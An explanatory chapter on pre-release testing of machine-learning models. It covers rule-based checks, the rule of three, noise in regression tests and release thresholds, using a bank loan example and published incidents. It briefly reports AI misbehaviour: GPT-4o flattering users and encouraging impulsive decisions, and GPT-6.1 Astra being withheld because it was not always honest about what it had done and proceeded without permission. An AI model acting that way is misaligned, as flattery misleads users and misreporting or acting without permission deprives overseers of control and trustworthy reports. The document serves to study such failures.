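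Adebayo also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to sell. They saw each model's predictions and heat maps, and judged the models mainly by whether the predicted breed was right. That was enough for them to reject a model with random weights in its top layer, which was right 9.8% of the time. It helped less with a model that had learned to recognise backgrounds, such as a motorway behind every pug. That model scored 99.1% on photos with the same backgrounds, compared with 91.0% for the normal model on ordinary photos. Testing it on pugs in other places would have exposed the problem without a heat map.

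### Rules that miss, age or conflict

The main objection to rules is that they cover only the failures somebody foresaw, or those that break a pattern in the existing data. The bank would write a rule about premature labels only if somebody there already suspected them. A model can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong about most applicants. For example, a model that gives every applicant a default probability of 5% will never break a limit on its outputs or make inconsistent predictions.

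Rules also need updating. If the bank expects average predicted risk to stay between 3% and 6%, a recession could trigger an alarm every day even if the model works properly. Naik and colleagues inferred their street-photo rules from one collection of images. The detector's predictions broke an average of 7.8 rules per image on new photos from that collection and 15.3 on photos from a second collection. Worse predictions probably caused some of the increase. But the normal sizes and positions of objects depend on the camera, so some of the rules may not have fitted the second collection.

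As a set of rules grows, some rules can conflict with others. Suppose one rule requires a default probability of at least 0.3 for anyone with four missed payments, and another allows at most 0.2 for anyone who earns over 150,000. Each sounds reasonable, but no prediction can satisfy both for an applicant who earns over 150,000 and has four missed payments.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured how often rules conflict in classifiers that consist entirely of learned rules. Two rules conflict if they predict different outcomes and some valid input satisfies the conditions of both. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% conflicted in classifiers from Orange, a popular data-analysis program, and 99% in those from another program, Boomer. Boomer is designed to combine the votes of many rules, so conflicts are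 part of its design, but they make its predictions harder to explain.

These figures are for rules that make predictions. Hand-written output checks may conflict less often, but the same method can find conflicts in both. A solver takes the conditions of two rules, along with facts such as "an income above 150,000 is also above 100,000", and searches for an input that satisfies them all. For output checks, it must also confirm that no prediction could satisfy both rules. The Orange classifiers had 175 rules on average, and checking every pair took an average of 76 seconds, although 12 of the 127 classifiers exceeded the one-hour limit.

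Despite these objections, simple checks are useful because they require few resources and people can read them. A loan officer who disagrees with a rule can point to the number that should change, but can't do that with the weights of a learned detector. A rule that raises too many alarms is also easy to remove.

Simple checks also set a standard for more elaborate methods. A one-line formula matched DeepGini, which had looked like a clear advance when researchers compared it only with neuron coverage and surprise. DuFP has passed a comparison with a simple check, most clearly on altered inputs. For a fair comparison, a team should let both methods flag the same number of cases and count the errors each one finds. It should also count the errors that only one method finds, because these may make a method worth keeping even if its total is lower.

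## What passing the checks before release shows

Suppose the loan model has passed everything. Its held-out accuracy is 90%, the training run broke none of the team's rules, and a loan officer found nothing wrong with its answers to 1,000 test applications. The bank can go from this result to a release only if four premises hold:

1. The checks cover the failures that matter.
2. The test inputs resemble real use.
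3. The system the team tested is the one it releases.
4. Seeing no failures means that the failure rate is low enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two large developers of language models, have published accounts of defects that their own checks missed. These accounts show how each of the first three premises can be false. Whether the fourth is true depends partly on arithmetic.

### Failures that no check covered

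On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chat service ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

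| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI went ahead with the release because the trial users had responded well. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The next day the company began returning everyone to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

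The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing this because it also measured whether people liked the answers. The evaluation blindness was incidental, since a test for sycophancy could have exposed the problem.

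OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and said it would block a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. The new tests should help catch sycophancy in later models, but they won't catch a behavior nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No drop in test scores revealed the problem. The cause was a reward meant to teach an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit of using these words then spread to answers given without that personality. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because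 its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

A simple check could have caught this defect. A tester gives the old and new models the same prompts, counts the words in their answers, and looks at every word that has become more than twice as common. The tester doesn't have to think of checking for "goblins" beforehand. Rare words need a large sample, and the list would include many harmless changes, but a person could read it in a few minutes.

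A check can also give the wrong result. OpenAI (2026) misconfigured HealthBench, a health evaluation, when testing its model GPT-6 Astra, and corrected the published scores 19 days after the release. Running the same test on an older model with a known score is an easy way to look for such mistakes.

### Test inputs and real use

A fixed test set asks every version of a model the same questions, which makes the scores easy to compare. But it measures only what its writers decided to ask and score. The team behind the language model 801-30B also examined what the model wrote in reply to greetings and common questions. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how AI agents looked for strange patterns in these replies during two pilot runs, then traced the patterns to faults in the training data:

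| Prompt | What the model wrote | Fault in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The word "deepseek" | Something like a secret access key, then the same block of settings over and over | Poorly cleaned configuration files among the code |
| A request for a dinner recommendation | A multiple-choice question about whether a sentence makes sense, which it went on to solve | Weak filtering of artificial questions |
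| A "New Example" heading | An endless series of nearly identical division problems | Too little variety in the instructions for generating artificial data |

For each pattern, the agents wrote a detector and ran it on all 1,053 subsets of the training data. People decided which matches to investigate first. The agents then traced the suspicious subsets back through the six data pipelines, inspecting the intermediate data from more than 30 processing stages until they found the stage that caused the problem. They proposed a repair, a person approved or rejected it, and the team re-evaluated the model after each approved repair.

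Fixed tests could easily have missed these faults. For example, a multiple-choice exam would barely lower the score of a model that produces multiple-choice questions too often. The pilots also ended early enough for the team to repair the data before using most of its computation. They stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, while the main run used about 11.8 trillion.

The effect of the repairs is harder to judge. The average score on 22 benchmarks, measured after 1 trillion tokens, rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. But the team changed the data and the training settings together, and in describing the three repairs it doesn't say how much rarer the patterns became.

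Greetings and dinner questions are still prompts that somebody chose. OpenAI gets closer to real use with a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and uses the failure rate to forecast how common failures will be after release. It can then check the forecast against real conversations with the released model. The Decoder reports that the forecasts for GPT-5 models correctly predicted whether failures would become more or less common 92% of the time, but a team also needs to know the size of the change.

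The tasks still have to come from people like those who will use the released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI's staff may give a model different work than its customers do. Replayed conversations come from people who were talking to the old model, and they may ask more of a better one. Similarly, a bank can replay last month's loan applications, but these will not include the kinds of applicant that a new advertising campaign brings in.

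### The tested system and the released one

Users began to complain about Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults, all of them in the software that runs the models:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company shared out traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
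- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a bad setting on one type of processor sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **Lost tokens.** To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. It used a fast, approximate routine that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround for a floating-point problem had hidden this bug, and the bug surfaced in late August when engineers removed the workaround.

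Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and its usual process includes releasing changes to a small group first. The company gives two main reasons why these checks missed the faults: the evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that badly affects a small share of requests may also barely change the average score. Suppose that accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on requests sent to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point.

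User reports led to the investigation, but slowly, because they were hard to tell from ordinary complaints at first and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate routine with an exact one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. The character test is very simple, and it would probably have exposed the second fault within hours if it had been running on live answers.

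Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The first came on 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, accepting a slight loss of quality that its tests had shown. Users minded the loss more than the company had expected.

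The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which left Claude without its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But many of the staff used a different build from the public one, and even in the public version, an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most sessions. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, a condition few tests include.

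The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Outsiders could see some of this in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from investigating first to editing first. A developer could track that by counting the files the model reads before each edit. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug with the newer model Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug that the company already knew about, and it doesn't measure the false-positive rate.

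### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose now that the first three premises hold, and the loan model has made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. If it fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester can look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

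*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. For a service with a million uses a day, that means up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the team would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations, cannot measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost five times a day.

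The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the loan officer notices only half of the model's mistakes, the bound doubles to 0.6%. It also assumes independent trials, meaning that one result does not make another more or less likely. Several things can break this assumption:

- **Near-copies.** If the 1,000 applications are really 50 applications with 20 small variations each, and the variations rarely affect whether the model fails, the test is worth about 50 trials. The bound is then about 6%.
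- **Shared conditions.** Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones go there too. A thousand messages from a few conversations could therefore all miss the fault, or nearly all hit it.
- **Repairs between tests.** If the team fixes each failure and reruns the same 1,000 cases until none fail, the final clean result mostly shows that the team fixed those cases.

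The rule holds even if failures cluster in real use, as long as the tester samples at random from all uses, but the bound applies only to the average failure rate. The rate can be much higher within a small group of uses. For example, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. If all of a model's failures fell in a group that size, an overall rate of 0.3% would mean a rate of 12% within the group. To get a bound of 0.3% for the group, the tester needs 1,000 trials from it without a failure, as in a stratified stress test.

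The bound can also stop being valid. For example, a failure rate measured in early August would have been badly out of date after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic.

### Choosing a release threshold

Somebody has to decide which results should stop a release. OpenAI weighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o against good metrics and released the model. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more persistent at finishing tasks, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) lists the two areas where it had become worse: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

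A threshold for comparing scores has to allow for noise. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one unchanged model ten times on the same 150 maths problems. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. Half of those differences would be gains, so a team that blocked any release whose score dropped by at least 3 points would have blocked this unchanged model about 11% of the time. A paired test, which compares the two runs problem by problem, raised no false alarms.

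The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the bank's new model would earn 50,000 a week more than the old one, so four more weeks of testing cost 200,000. A serious defect, such as ignoring missed payments, would cost 5 million in bad loans, and the extra testing would find it 80% of the time. If *q* is the probability that the model has such a defect, given the results so far, the extra testing is worth it when

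*q* × 0.8 × 5,000,000 > 200,000,

that is, when *q* is above 5%.

The bank now has to estimate *q*. Say that one in ten of its new models has had a serious defect, and that its checks raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models. After a clean result, the decision depends on the recall of the checks:

| Recall | Chance of a serious defect after a clean result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | Release |
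| 50% | 5.5% | Test for four more weeks |

The test report looks the same in both rows. The bank can estimate recall by planting faults in copies of the model and counting how many the checks catch, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

The bank could also use the new model for just 5% of applicants at first. If it notices a defect just as quickly, the loss falls from 5 million to 250,000. A small release suits products whose failures show up fast. OpenAI took a few days to see that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. A borrower may take years to default, so the bank would notice a broken input field long before it noticed that the model judged risk badly.

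The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone but the bank. A defective model may turn down applicants who would have repaid. If the bank counted another 5 million for the harm to them, the threshold would fall from 5% to 2.5%.
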